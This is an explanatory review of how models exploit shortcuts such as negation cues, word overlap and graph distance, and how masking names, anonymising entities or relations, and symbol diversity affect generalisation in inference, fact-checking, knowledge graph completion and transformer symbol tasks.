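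One remedy is to give more weight to training claims that pair a telltale phrase with an unusual label. This raised BERT's score on the new pairs to 61.6% and lowered its ordinary score to 84.6%. A method called product of experts did better. It multiplies the model's probabilities during training by those of a claim-only model. Suppose the claim-only model gives "refutes" a probability of 0.9 because of "did not". If "refutes" is correct, the combined error is already small and the main model learns little from the example. If "supports" is correct, the main model can reduce the error only by finding support in the evidence. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), this method raised accuracy on the symmetric test by 9.8 points, from 56.5% to 66.3% according to *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020). That is still far below the 84.5% the same model scored on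 ordinary pairs.

### Reading shared words as support

The other shortcut does use both texts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models assume a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. A model following this rule would wrongly conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor. They found 2,158 examples in MultiNLI's training data that support the rule and only 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation.

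The HANS test contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. In every pair, all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, but the hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of them. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI, and the table shows its accuracy on five of the 30 HANS templates.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? | BERT correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors were supported by the tourists | The tourists supported the authors | Yes | 100% |
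| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | No | 0% |
| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | No | 0% |
| The doctors advised the presidents and the tourists | The presidents advised the tourists | No | 39% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor | The senators ran | No | 50% |

People also make mistakes on HANS, but of a different kind. Crowd workers were about equally accurate when the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) and when it didn't (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

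BERT did very well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to its training data, so its earlier failure was largely due to the data. But when they withheld some templates, so that the added examples included passive premises only where the hypothesis did not follow, BERT scored 0% on passive premises where it did follow. BERT had apparently replaced the overlap rule with the rule that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

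Small recent language models can also learn the overlap rule. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B on MultiNLI examples chosen so that word overlap agreed with the label 99% of the time. The model scored 95.8% on a test with the same pattern and 81.1% on a balanced one. Gemma 3 1B scored 93.7% and 82.3%. The balanced scores fell only modestly as Singh strengthened the pattern, so most of the gap came from higher scores on the test with the same pattern.

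HANS contains no names, only nouns such as "doctor" and "senator". If it did, consistent placeholders would turn the misleading pair into "PERSON1 was paid by PERSON2" and "PERSON1 paid PERSON2", which have the same word overlap as before. Negation would also survive masking, since "PERSON1 did not visit PLACE1" still contains "did not". Both shortcuts therefore satisfy f(π(x)) = f(x), and masking names creates no training pressure against either of them.

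### Masking claims and evidence

In *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019) used masking to help models transfer from one fact-checking dataset to another. They had noticed that 31 of 34 statements containing "American Author" had the same label, a pattern unlikely to hold elsewhere. They used two datasets, FEVER and the Fake News Challenge (FNC), which pairs headlines with the text of news articles. Their model was decomposable attention, a fairly small network that matches words in the claim with words in the evidence and weights each word.

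They first examined which words misled a transferred model. They trained one copy on FEVER and one on FNC, ran both on FEVER, and selected the examples that only the FEVER-trained copy got right. From these, they took the evidence words that were among the three most heavily weighted by the FNC-trained copy but not by the other. These were mostly nouns, and 43.1% of the noun phrases involved were named entities. But this analysis covers only the FNC-trained copy's mistakes, so it doesn't show whether that copy gave names less weight when it was right.

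The table shows their masks on one example, with the evidence shortened. In the tags, "c" marks something that appears in the claim, and "e" marks something that appears only in the evidence.

| Mask | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | With Singapore Airlines, the Airbus A380 entered commercial service | The A380 … entered commercial service on 25 October 2007 with Singapore Airlines |
| Deletion | With, the entered commercial service | The A380 … entered commercial service on with |
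| Type tags | With organization, the miscellaneous entered commercial service | The A380 … entered commercial service on date with organization |
| Overlap tags | With organization-c1, the misc-c1 entered commercial service | The A380 … entered commercial service on date-e2 with organization-c1 |
| Overlap and word-class tags | With organization-c1, the artifact-c1 motion-c1 commercial act-c1 | The A380 … motion-c1 commercial act-c1 on date-e4 date-e5 date-e6 with organization-c1 |

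The overlap tags are consistent placeholders that also show which text an entity comes from. The word-class tags extend the masking to ordinary nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so a tag for motion replaces "entered". The software failed to recognise "A380" in the evidence, so the tags don't show that both texts are about the same aircraft.

The next table gives the scores. The scores for the original text come from *Students Who Study Together Learn Better* (Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu, 2021), where the same group reprinted them.

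| Mask | FEVER to FEVER | FEVER to FNC | FNC to FNC | FNC to FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 48.9% | 69.0% | 41.2% |
| Deletion | 75.3% | 40.2% | 66.5% | 33.3% |
| Type tags | 76.2% | 46.3% | 69.4% | 35.7% |
| Overlap tags | 82.3% | 53.6% | 65.9% | 46.5% |
| Overlap and word-class tags | 75.3% | 46.7% | 45.5% | 51.8% |

Suntwal and colleagues write that all their masking approaches improved transfer, but type tags alone lowered it in both directions. Transfer improved only when the tags also recorded overlap between claim and evidence, which raised scores over type tags alone by 7.3 points on FNC and 10.8 on FEVER. Hiding the names may therefore have contributed nothing. Suntwal and colleagues could have tested this by keeping the names and marking the shared ones, as Wang, Onishi and colleagues did with news questions.

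The FNC scores are hard to interpret. About 73% of FNC's examples are labeled "unrelated", so if these scores are plain accuracies, always answering "unrelated" would beat every model in the table. Elsewhere the paper describes the gain from overlap tags as a gain in "FNC score", so the scores in the table may instead use the challenge's official measure. On FEVER, the model trained on FNC scored 33.3% after deletion, which is exactly chance.

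Overlap matters because evidence about one airline can't support a claim about another, and plain type tags don't distinguish the two. But a model may also use the overlap tags without checking what the evidence states. For some FEVER claims labeled "not enough information", the evidence is a random Wikipedia sentence, which will rarely mention the same entities. A model can then predict the label from the absence of shared tags. Separate scores for each label would show how much of the gain came from such cases, but Suntwal and colleagues report only overall scores.

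A model can transfer better without learning more about relational structure. McCoy and colleagues included decomposable attention in their HANS experiments because it ignores word order. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, and adding HANS-like training examples didn't help where word order was essential. With overlap tags, this network still treats "person-c1 paid person-c2" and "person-c2 paid person-c1" as the same set of words, so it can't learn who did what to whom.

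Recording which mentions refer to the same entity doesn't help on every task. Sage and Greco (2026), in *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, trained RoBERTa to judge whether US presidents had answered interviewers' questions clearly. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, was 0.585 without masking, 0.570 with one generic PERSON token and 0.566 with a consistent placeholder for each person. The two masked scores differ by less than the variation between training runs. Knowing who is who may matter less for judging whether an answer is evasive than for checking a claim. Sage and Greco masked only people's names and didn't test transfer to other interviews, where masking might have been more useful.

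### Training a masked model with an unmasked teacher

The group behind the 2019 study later switched to BERT, and masking alone gave disappointing results. In *Data and Model Distillation as a Solution for Domain-transferable Fact Verification* (Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu, 2021), they used more specific type tags, such as "author" instead of "person", and again numbered the entities to show overlap. To recover what masking removes, they trained a teacher model that reads the original text together with a student model that reads the masked text. Both learn from the correct labels, and an extra term in the training error penalises the squared difference between their predictions.

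| Model | FEVER to FEVER | FEVER to FNC | FNC to FNC | FNC to FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original text | 94.2% | 68.9% | 96.4% | 73.2% |
| BERT, masked text | 92.0% | 54.3% | 96.2% | 63.0% |
| Student, masked text | 89.4% | 73.1% | 98.9% | 74.6% |

Masking alone lowered transfer by 14.7 points in one direction and 10.2 in the other, even though the tags recorded overlap. A student model trained with a teacher did slightly better than ordinary BERT, but its 73.1% on FNC is about what always answering "unrelated" would score.

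Mithun and colleagues suggest that making two models agree may reduce overfitting, so the student's advantage may have little to do with names. One could check this by training two models together, both on the original text.

*Students Who Study Together Learn Better* provides some indirect evidence. It trains four student models together, one on the original text and three on differently masked versions, and keeps the best. When the students were trained on FEVER, the best was the one given the original text. With one version of BERT, its accuracy on FNC was 75.4%, compared with 66.7% for ordinary training, so a model that saw every name gained 8.7 points from training alongside models given masked text. When the students were trained on FNC, the best was usually the one given overlap tags. Mithun and colleagues suggest that FNC's smaller training set makes overfitting to names more likely,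 and that its longer evidence leaves enough information after masking.

### When removing one cue helps

In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) studied what models learn after researchers remove a cue. They built six tasks, each with two artificial cues. The first was a particular word or number that tended to go with a label, and the second was a form of overlap, such as the same phrase added to both sentences. They then discouraged BERT from using the first cue and left the second alone, as a researcher unaware of the second would.

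The table shows four of the tasks before and after reweighting, which gives less weight to training examples that the first cue already predicts. Reliance is the share of answers that agree with a cue, so 0.5 means the model ignores it. Accuracy is measured on examples with neither cue.

| Task | Reliance on the word or number | Reliance on overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers of two lists | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
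| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Evaluate "and" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.49 | 0.64 → 0.90 | 100% → 99.7% |
| Resolve pronouns by common sense | 0.92 → 0.47 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 51.1% |

Reweighting stopped the model from using the first cue, and the model then relied more on overlap in all six tasks. Product of experts had the same effect. A third method, which makes the model less confident on examples with the first cue, had mixed effects. A researcher who tested only for the first cue would have concluded that the model had improved.

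In a second experiment, the overlap cue was absent, so the model had no other planted shortcut to use. Reweighting then raised accuracy at comparing first numbers from 86.7% to 95.5%. On the pronoun task, accuracy stayed near 50% because BERT couldn't learn the task with or without the cue. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that removing a cue can help if the model can learn the task. Even then, removing the cue doesn't always help. BERT could compare the sums of five numbers with 85.3% accuracy, but none of the three methods improved on this.

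These methods change how a model learns from its examples, whereas masking changes the text. But consistent placeholders preserve a cue similar to word overlap, and a model that can't see names could rely on it in the same way. A version of HANS with placeholders could test for this, but neither Suntwal and colleagues nor Mithun and colleagues report such a test.

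## Completing knowledge graphs without entity identities

In inference and fact-checking, the shortcuts that remain after masking come from the wording of the text. A knowledge graph has no wording, only facts of the form (head, relation, tail), such as (Ann, parent of, Ben). The entities are the nodes of the graph, and the relations are labelled arrows between them. Knowledge graphs are always incomplete, so researchers train models to predict the missing facts. Given (Ann, grandparent of, ?), a model scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer. The usual measure, Hits@10, is the share of questions for which the right entity gets one of the ten highest scores.

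A model that can't tell who the entities are can still use more than the relations, because an anonymous graph shows how far apart two entities are. On most of the standard tests, distance alone is nearly enough to do well.

### Replacing identities with positions

Most early models learned one vector for each entity. The vectors of the basketball players LeBron James and Anthony Davis, for example, might both record a connection with the Los Angeles Lakers, which would let the model predict that they are teammates. But a player added to the graph after training has no vector, so the model can't predict anything about him without more training.

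Teru, Denis and Hamilton (2019), in *Inductive Relation Prediction by Subgraph Reasoning*, introduced GraIL, a model without entity vectors. To score a possible fact (u, r, v), it takes these steps:

1. Find the nodes that lie on short paths between u and v.
2. Label each such node i with two distances, (d(i, u), d(i, v)).
3. Run a graph neural network, in which each node repeatedly updates its vector using those of its neighbours, and compute a score from the result.

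GraIL does keep a learned vector for each relation, so "parent of" means the same in training and in the test.

A small invented family shows what such a model should learn. The training graph states that Ann is a parent of Ben, Ben is a parent of Cara, and Ann is a grandparent of Cara. The test graph contains only new people. Dora is a parent of Emil, who is a parent of Finn. Dora is also a sister of Hugo, who is a parent of Iris. Whose grandparent is Dora? The rule to find is

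grandparent of(X, Z) ← parent of(X, Y) ∧ parent of(Y, Z).

| Candidate | Relations on the path from Dora | Person in between | Label of that person | Grandchild? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | parent of, parent of | Emil | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Iris | sister of, parent of | Hugo | (1, 1) | No |

The position labels are the same for both candidates, so only the relations can separate Finn from Iris. GraIL can do this with two layers. The first passes a signal from Dora along "parent of" arrows only, which reaches Emil but not Hugo. The second does the same from Emil and reaches Finn. Teru and colleagues proved that for any rule that is a chain of k relations, some setting of a k-layer GraIL gives a non-zero score exactly when the chain exists. GraIL can therefore represent the rule, but training might still produce a different one.

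Teru and colleagues made 12 datasets whose training and test graphs have no entities in common. When each right answer was ranked against 50 random wrong ones, GraIL had a higher Hits@10 than three rule-learning methods on 10 of the 12. They argue that GraIL can only succeed by learning what the relations imply, because it receives only structure. The Google DeepMind team made the same argument by elimination about anonymised news. When Teru and colleagues gave every node the same label, removing the information about its position, a summary measure of precision and recall fell from 91.7 to 82.1 on one dataset. This shows that GraIL used the nodes' positions, but a position includes plain distance as well as a place in a chain of relations.

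### A score that ignores the relations

Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang (2024), in *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, tested how far distance alone would go. They used Personalized PageRank, a relative of the score that Google developed for web pages. Imagine a walker who starts at the known entity s and keeps moving to a random neighbour, but at each step has a probability α of jumping back to s. An entity's score is the share of time that the walker spends there:

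prₛ = α Σₖ (1 − α)ᵏ Wᵏ xₛ,

where xₛ places the walker at s and Wᵏ moves it k random steps. The factor (1 − α)ᵏ gives long walks less weight, so nearby entities tend to score higher. The score ignores relation types and involves no training.

In the invented family, with α = 0.15, Emil and Hugo each score 0.23, and Finn and Iris each score 0.10. PageRank can't distinguish Dora's grandchild from her niece, and it ranks her son above both. But Hits@10 counts the answer as correct if Finn is anywhere in the top ten, and in a graph of a thousand people, most of them far from Dora, he probably would be.

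The table averages the Hits@10 scores that Shomer and colleagues report, this time with every entity in the graph as a candidate.

| Tests | Best trained model | PageRank |
|---|---|---|
| 7 graphs with the same entities in training and test | 53.0% | 15.4% |
| 10 datasets with new entities | 59.8% | 47.7% |
| 8 datasets with new entities and new relations | 27.0% | 20.6% |

PageRank performs poorly when the entities are familiar, but on the datasets designed to require reasoning about relations, it reaches more than three quarters of the best trained model's score. On one of them it beats that model, 22.5% to 14.6%.

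As with classifiers that see only the hypothesis, this shows that the tests are weak, but not what the trained models use. Shomer and colleagues left GraIL out of their experiments because it is too slow. GraIL's original test was probably even easier to pass using distance, since 50 random wrong answers will mostly be far away. Random guessing would have scored about 20% on that test.

The shortcut comes from how researchers kept the test entities unfamiliar. Teru and colleagues picked random entities from a large graph, collected the neighbourhoods around them as the training graph, deleted those facts from the large graph, and sampled the test graph from what remained. The deletion removes paths, so random pairs, which have few short connections, end up farther apart, while two entities that share a true fact stay close because they usually have many other short connections.

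In FB15k-237, a graph from the Freebase database, wrong answers are on average 0.46 steps farther from the known entity than right ones. In datasets sampled from it that have new entities and relations, the gap is 2.42 steps, and PageRank's score rises from 2.7% to 21.4%. Shomer and colleagues tried 17 settings of the sampling procedure on this graph, and PageRank never scored below 16.6%.

They then built new datasets by dividing each graph into clusters with many links inside them and few between them, so that separating the clusters breaks few paths. For FB15k-237, the gap returned to 0.48 steps and PageRank's score fell to 10.8%. On two test graphs from the biomedical database HetioNet, PageRank scored 3.2% and 2.2%, while the best trained models scored 72.8% and 85.1%, so trained models can learn far more than distance. *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*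 (2026) raised the best scores to 86.1% and 90.8%.

The shortcut remains in the new datasets from WordNet, a database of word meanings. PageRank scored 66.2% and 24.0% on them, close to the best trained models' 75.5% and 29.4%. The shortcut was already in the original WordNet graph, so careful sampling couldn't remove it.

Shomer and colleagues conclude that removing the shortcut hurts performance, with an average relative drop of 40.6% on WordNet and 9.5% on FB15k-237. But both averages include PageRank itself. Without it, the drop on FB15k-237 is only 1.5%, and the two strongest models, NBFNet and RED-GNN, improved slightly. Distance evidently contributed little to those two models' old scores, although the old and new graphs also differ in size and density. A conflict test, in which the right answer is no closer than the wrong ones, as with Finn and Iris, would measure reliance on distance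 more directly.

### Hiding the relations as well

GraIL can't handle relations it didn't see in training. *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Galkin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) removed this limit with ULTRA, which has no fixed vectors for entities or relations. ULTRA first builds a second graph whose nodes are the relations. Two relations have a link if they share an entity, and the link has one of four types, depending on whether that entity is the head or tail in each. Dora is the head of both a "parent of" and a "sister of" fact, so these relations have a head-to-head link. Emil is the tail of one "parent of" fact and the head of another, so "parent of" has a tail-to-head link with itself.

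Renaming the relations to R1 and R2 changes none of this. One network computes a vector for each relation from these links, starting from the relation in the question. A second network then uses the vectors to score entities in the original graph.

Galkin and colleagues trained ULTRA on three graphs and tested it on others without further training. Their main measure was mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. Across 40 graphs, ULTRA scored 0.395, compared with 0.344 for the best published models, each trained for a particular graph. Merging the four link types into one lowered the average over 54 graphs from 0.366 to 0.316, so ULTRA uses how relations connect.

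The rebuilt datasets provide better evidence because distance helps less on them. The table gives Hits@10 on the four test graphs with new relations. For this comparison, Shomer and colleagues retrained ULTRA without the graph each dataset came from.

| Test graph | PageRank | Best model trained on the dataset | ULTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase, first | 9.1% | 27.5% | 69.6% |
| Freebase, second | 12.4% | 33.3% | 64.5% |
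| Wikidata, first | 10.9% | 47.7% | 45.7% |
| Wikidata, second | 15.4% | 26.5% | 91.1% |

ULTRA's scores are far too high to come from distance alone. Some of its lead over the other models may come from its larger training set, though. On rebuilt datasets with new entities but familiar relations, it did about as well as the best trained models.

Hiding the relations can also prevent a model from telling them apart. Kim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Flock*, give the example of a graph of *Star Wars* characters in which "like" and "dislike" form the same pattern, so ULTRA must give the two relations identical vectors. Flock instead takes random walks through the graph, renames the nodes 1, 2, 3 and the relations α, β in order of appearance, and averages its predictions over several runs. Because the walks are random, "like" and "dislike" can receive different vectors within a run.

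On artificial puzzles that require this, ULTRA and two of its successors scored 50%, which is chance, and Flock scored 100%. Kim and colleagues tested the models on the same puzzles they had trained on, so the scores measure only what each network can represent. On 54 ordinary graphs, Flock had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.391, and TRIX, one of the two successors, had 0.390. The limitation seems to matter little for predicting entities in practice, although Flock was clearly better at predicting relations.

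*A Prompt-Based Knowledge Graph Foundation Model for Universal In-Context Reasoning* (2024) reports that on Metafam, a dataset of family relations, ULTRA scored 0.238 without further training and 0.997 after training on Metafam's own training graph. ULTRA still sees no names after that training, so the anonymous structure must contain enough information to answer nearly every question, even though ULTRA's general training hadn't taught it to use that information.

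*Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (Pradel, 2026) showed that this kind of transfer doesn't need a special network. Pradel turned every fact into a node linked to its head, its tail and an anonymous node for its relation. A standard graph network, trained for 30 minutes on 4,245 facts, then averaged 0.356 on 40 datasets, against 0.373 for ULTRA. But 18 of the 40 are old datasets on which Shomer and colleagues had tested PageRank, so near-equal scores on those are weak evidence that the network learned the same relational rules.

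Anonymity made five entities in one dataset indistinguishable to the network, because they had no known facts and so no information could reach them through the graph. The network happened to rank these five above every other candidate on all 1,194 questions, and it scored 0.106, compared with 0.473 for ULTRA.

### Hiding rows or single cells in a database

Relational databases have a similar structure, with rows as entities and keys that link rows across tables. In *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners*, Wu, Dwivedi and Leskovec (2025) pretrained a model on such data by masking all the contents of some rows and training it to generate the missing values as text. A graph network condenses a row and its linked rows into vectors, and the language model Llama 3.2 1B generates text from these vectors.

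Here the model must predict the hidden content, as SpanBERT had to fill in the names that Yan and colleagues hid. If a driver's row is hidden, the model must predict the driver's details from linked rows, such as race results.

Wu and colleagues also tried hiding only some cells of a row, and the resulting model did much worse at predicting future events. On a Formula 1 database, its area under the ROC curve (where 50 is chance) was 58.68, compared with 71.74 for the model trained with whole rows hidden. On a database of Amazon reviews, it was 55.24, compared with 64.10.

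They hypothesise that visible cells provide a shortcut. A model can often predict a missing value from other values in the same row, such as a country from a city, so it may not learn to use the links between tables. Hiding the whole row removes the shortcut.

The explanation is plausible, but the scores don't establish it, because they measure how well the model predicts events, and a model can do that without using links. The paper's main results include scores almost identical to these: 71.84 for predicting whether a driver will fail to finish a race and 64.10 for predicting whether a product will receive reviews. LightGBM, a conventional method that uses only a single table, scored 68.56 and 62.54 on those tasks. It learned from labelled examples, so the comparison isn't even, but it shows that scores in this range don't require links.

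Other differences between the two kinds of masking could also explain the gap. With hidden cells, Llama had direct access to the remaining values, so the graph network may have been trained less to pass information to it. Hiding whole rows also gives the model more text to reconstruct. Wu and colleagues pretrained only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. They also attribute their good results on Formula 1 partly to information about the drivers already stored in Llama's parameters, which it could use without the links. A more direct test would scramble the links between tables and compare how much each model's performance drops. If hiding rows taught the model to use the links, its performance should drop far more.

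## Symbol tasks in which learning the relation can be proved

Most of the experiments so far used test scores to judge whether a model had learned a relation or another shortcut. For some very simple tasks, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024) proved in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* that a simplified transformer (the type of network used in BERT and GPT) gives the right answers for names it has never seen, as long as its training data contain enough examples and enough different names.

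### Templates, wildcards and diversity

The simplest of their tasks is to tell whether two symbols are the same. It has two templates with labels:

αα → +1
αβ → −1

The Greek letters are wildcards. A substitution replaces each wildcard with a symbol, and different wildcards with different symbols. The training data might contain AA and BB with the label +1, and AB and BA with the label −1. The test uses CC and CD, whose symbols never occur in training, so a network that has memorised the training strings can't answer. Templates can also contain fixed words. In "α = 1; β = −1; print(α)", the variable names are wildcards and everything else is fixed.

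With high probability, the error on a test string satisfies

|f̂(x) − f*(z)| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ).

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the test string, such as CC, and z is its template, here αα.
- f̂(x) is the network's output and f*(z) is the correct label.
- n is the number of training examples.
- δ is a small number that one can choose. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−cn) over the random choice of training examples.
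- C and c are constants that depend on the task and the network's settings, but not on n or ρ.
- ρ is the diversity of the names in the training data.

For each template, a given symbol has some probability of being used in a substitution, and ρ is 1 divided by the largest of these probabilities across all symbols and templates. If there are m equally likely symbols, a given symbol appears in a string of type αα with probability 1/m and in a string of type αβ with probability 2/m, so ρ = m/2.

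| Symbols in training | ρ | √(1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.316 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.100 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.032 |

Using a hundred times as many symbols makes the second term ten times smaller, while adding training examples with the same 20 symbols would shrink only the first term. This suggests that if a model will have to handle unfamiliar names, training it on many varied names works better than training it on a few fixed placeholders. But the bound is only an upper limit and C is unknown, so it doesn't prove that 20 symbols are too few.

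It also matters whether the test inputs get placeholders. Suppose a program numbers the symbols in order of appearance. Every string of two equal symbols becomes 11 and every string of two different symbols becomes 12, so ρ is 1 and the network only has to memorise two strings. If the program also renumbers the test strings, CC becomes 11, CD becomes 12, and the memorised answers are right, but the program has done the comparing and the network hasn't learned to compare symbols. If the test strings keep their original symbols, the memorised answers don't help. This fits Adelani and colleagues' results, in which training on varied real names carried over to unmasked requests much better than training on type tags.

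### Why the proof works

The theorem covers a one-layer transformer in the limit of infinite width. Training changes only the final weights, and all the others keep their random starting values. The network's output for a new string then depends only on how similar that string is to each training string, as measured by a fixed function K(x, x′).

AA and BB may not be similar to each other, but they are equally similar to most other training strings, such as EF. This is because K doesn't change when one renames the symbols in both strings consistently, and a renaming that exchanges A and B leaves EF as it is. When there are many symbols, nearly all similarities therefore depend only on the templates:

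| New string | Similarity to most "same" strings | Similarity to most "different" strings |
|---|---|---|
| CC | K(CC, AA) | K(CC, AB) |
| CD | K(CD, AA) | K(CD, AB) |

CC has the same similarities as the "same" strings in the training data, so the network's output for CC is close to their average label, +1. This works if neither row of the table is a multiple of the other. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that the corresponding condition holds for the transformer, for any set of non-overlapping templates and almost all settings of the network. The transformer meets this condition because its attention mechanism compares the symbols within a string, and C matches C but not D.

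The exceptions are pairs of strings that share a symbol, such as AA and AB. Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, give formulas for how often two random training strings do so:

| Pair of strings | 20 symbols | 2,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Same and same | 5% | 0.05% |
| Same and different | 10% | 0.1% |
| Different and different | 19.5% | 0.2% |

They extended the result from predicting a number to choosing a label. They also showed that ρ is too coarse a measure. Two training sets can use every symbol equally often and have the same number of shared symbols, yet a model trained on one may generalise worse because the overlaps are concentrated in a few strings.

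The proof also shows that the network has to learn very little. Its output is roughly the average label of the training examples from the same template, so it would learn arbitrary labels for αα and αβ just as well. The theorem guarantees right answers for new names in familiar patterns, but it does not cover patterns missing from the training data. Models can fail on such patterns, as BERT did on a withheld type of HANS example. Ordinary language also has no short list of templates, unlike these tasks.

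### Fully connected networks

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved that a fully connected network, which has no attention mechanism, fails on these tasks however much training data it gets. Such a network has a separate input for each symbol in each position. The inputs for C and D are never active in training, so training cannot make the network treat them differently. Its output, averaged over random starting weights, is therefore the same number, a, for both CC and CD. The correct labels are +1 and −1, so the expected squared errors are at least (a − 1)² and (a + 1)². One of these is always at least 1, which is the error from answering 0 every time.

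This depends on how the network receives the symbols. In the proof, C in the first position and C in the second have nothing in common. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, instead gave every symbol a fixed random vector that is the same in both positions. A network with four hidden units can then compute

f = |s(z₁ + z₂)| − k|s(z₁ − z₂)|,

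where z₁ and z₂ are the two vectors, s adds up the entries of a vector, and k is a large number. If the symbols are the same, the second term is zero and f is positive. If they differ, f is negative with probability (2/π) arctan k, or about 94% for k = 10.

Tong and Pehlevan found that a network reaches a solution of this type if its hidden units change a lot during training. Such a network needed few symbols, and the length of the vectors made little difference. A network whose hidden units barely changed could also learn the task, but the number of symbols it needed grew at most with the square of the vectors' length. The transformer theorem assumes this second, less efficient kind of training. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained only the last layer of a real transformer, it generalised to new symbols, but it needed more examples and more passes through the data than when they trained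 every layer.

### Copying a symbol that never occurred in training

In the tasks above, the answer is a label. Transformers have more trouble when the answer is a new symbol. In the simplest such task, the template α has the label α, so a network trained on A → A, B → B and C → C should answer D when given D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, in the limit of high-dimensional symbol vectors, a network with only an attention layer doesn't reduce its error on D at the start of training. Training changes the weights mainly in the directions of the vectors for A, B and C. Random high-dimensional vectors are almost at right angles to one another, so these changes don't improve the answer for D. The proof covers only the beginning of training, but in their experiments, copying also got worse as the number of dimensions increased.

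They propose adding two trainable numbers to each attention head, a component that selects relevant positions in the input and passes on information from them. In the formulas, I is the identity matrix.

- To make repeated symbols easier to detect, they replace the matrix W_K W_Qᵀ, which determines where the head looks, with W_K W_Qᵀ + aI. This adds a term that is large when two positions hold the same symbol.
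- To make copying easier, they replace W_V W_Oᵀ, which determines what the head passes on, with W_V W_Oᵀ + bI. This adds b times the symbol's own vector to the output.

The identity matrix treats all symbols alike, so a value of b learned from A, B and C also works for D. With this change, the error on the unseen symbol provably falls from the start of training.

On several template tasks, the changes reduced the training data needed by about a factor of ten. However, these experiments drew n examples from an alphabet of n symbols, so the number of examples and symbol diversity always grew together, and the results can't show which mattered more.

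Boix-Adserà and colleagues also added both numbers to every head of GPT-2, which gave it 288 parameters on top of its 117 million, and trained it from scratch on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on one dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. These are decent gains for so few parameters, but predicting Wikipedia text better isn't evidence of better relational reasoning.

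### Several new symbols at once

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, tested transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?" The model writes out its reasoning before answering, so it has to copy symbols. They generated new problems throughout training and varied only the number of symbols, from 150 to 9,600, to separate the effect of symbol diversity from that of the amount of data. They kept another 100 symbols for the test.

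A standard transformer failed even when only the symbol in the question was new. Models with an added copying mechanism similar to bI handled this case early in training if they were trained with 600 or more symbols, but only the model trained with 9,600 still did so at the end. When all the symbols in a problem were new, models with the copying mechanism failed however many symbols they were trained with.

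Part of the reason is that the vectors for unused symbols become almost identical during training, so the model can hardly tell the symbols apart. Lazić and colleagues proved that each step of ordinary gradient descent multiplies the distance between two unused symbols' output vectors by at most

1 − λη + ηr²p,

where λ is the strength of weight decay (a standard penalty that shrinks weights), η is the size of the training step, r limits the length of the vectors that the network feeds into its last layer, and p is the highest probability it gives to either unused symbol. As the model learns that these symbols never occur, p approaches zero. Once r²p is less than λ, the factor is below 1 and the vectors move together. Keeping all symbol vectors at their random starting values prevented this, and those models did generalise to problems made up entirely of new symbols. Drawing new random vectors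 every 100 steps also worked, given enough symbols or the copying mechanism.

This is a practical concern for anyone who wants to add placeholders to an existing language model. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 unused, reserved tokens. In the smallest model, the vectors for these tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest model on logic problems that used unused tokens, adjectives or letters as symbols. It reached 90% accuracy after about 5,000 steps with the unused tokens and about 500 with adjectives or letters. The similar vectors may explain the delay, but the model had also already learned to process adjectives and letters.

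Işık and Li avoid the problem by not giving symbols individual vectors. Their network processes one copy of the input for each symbol, marking that symbol as "this one" and all the others as "another one". CD produces the copies "this, another" and "another, this", while CC produces only "this, this". The network applies the same weights to every copy and combines the results by averaging. Renaming the symbols only reorders the copies, so the answer changes only by the same renaming. This guarantee doesn't ensure that the answer is correct, but the network did better than GPT-5.2 at finding sequences of events that satisfy temporal logic formulas. Because the network needs a copy for each symbol, long inputs with many names take a lot of computation.

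### Networks that pass on only comparisons

A more radical approach stops information about individual objects from reaching the part of the network that decides on the answer. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, call this a relational bottleneck. For objects x₁ to x_N, only the values r(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of objects get through. Typically r is an inner product of two vectors, which measures their similarity.

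An early example is the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) of Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*. It processes a series of images as follows:

1. An encoder turns each image into a vector.
2. The network compares this vector with those of the earlier images in its memory.
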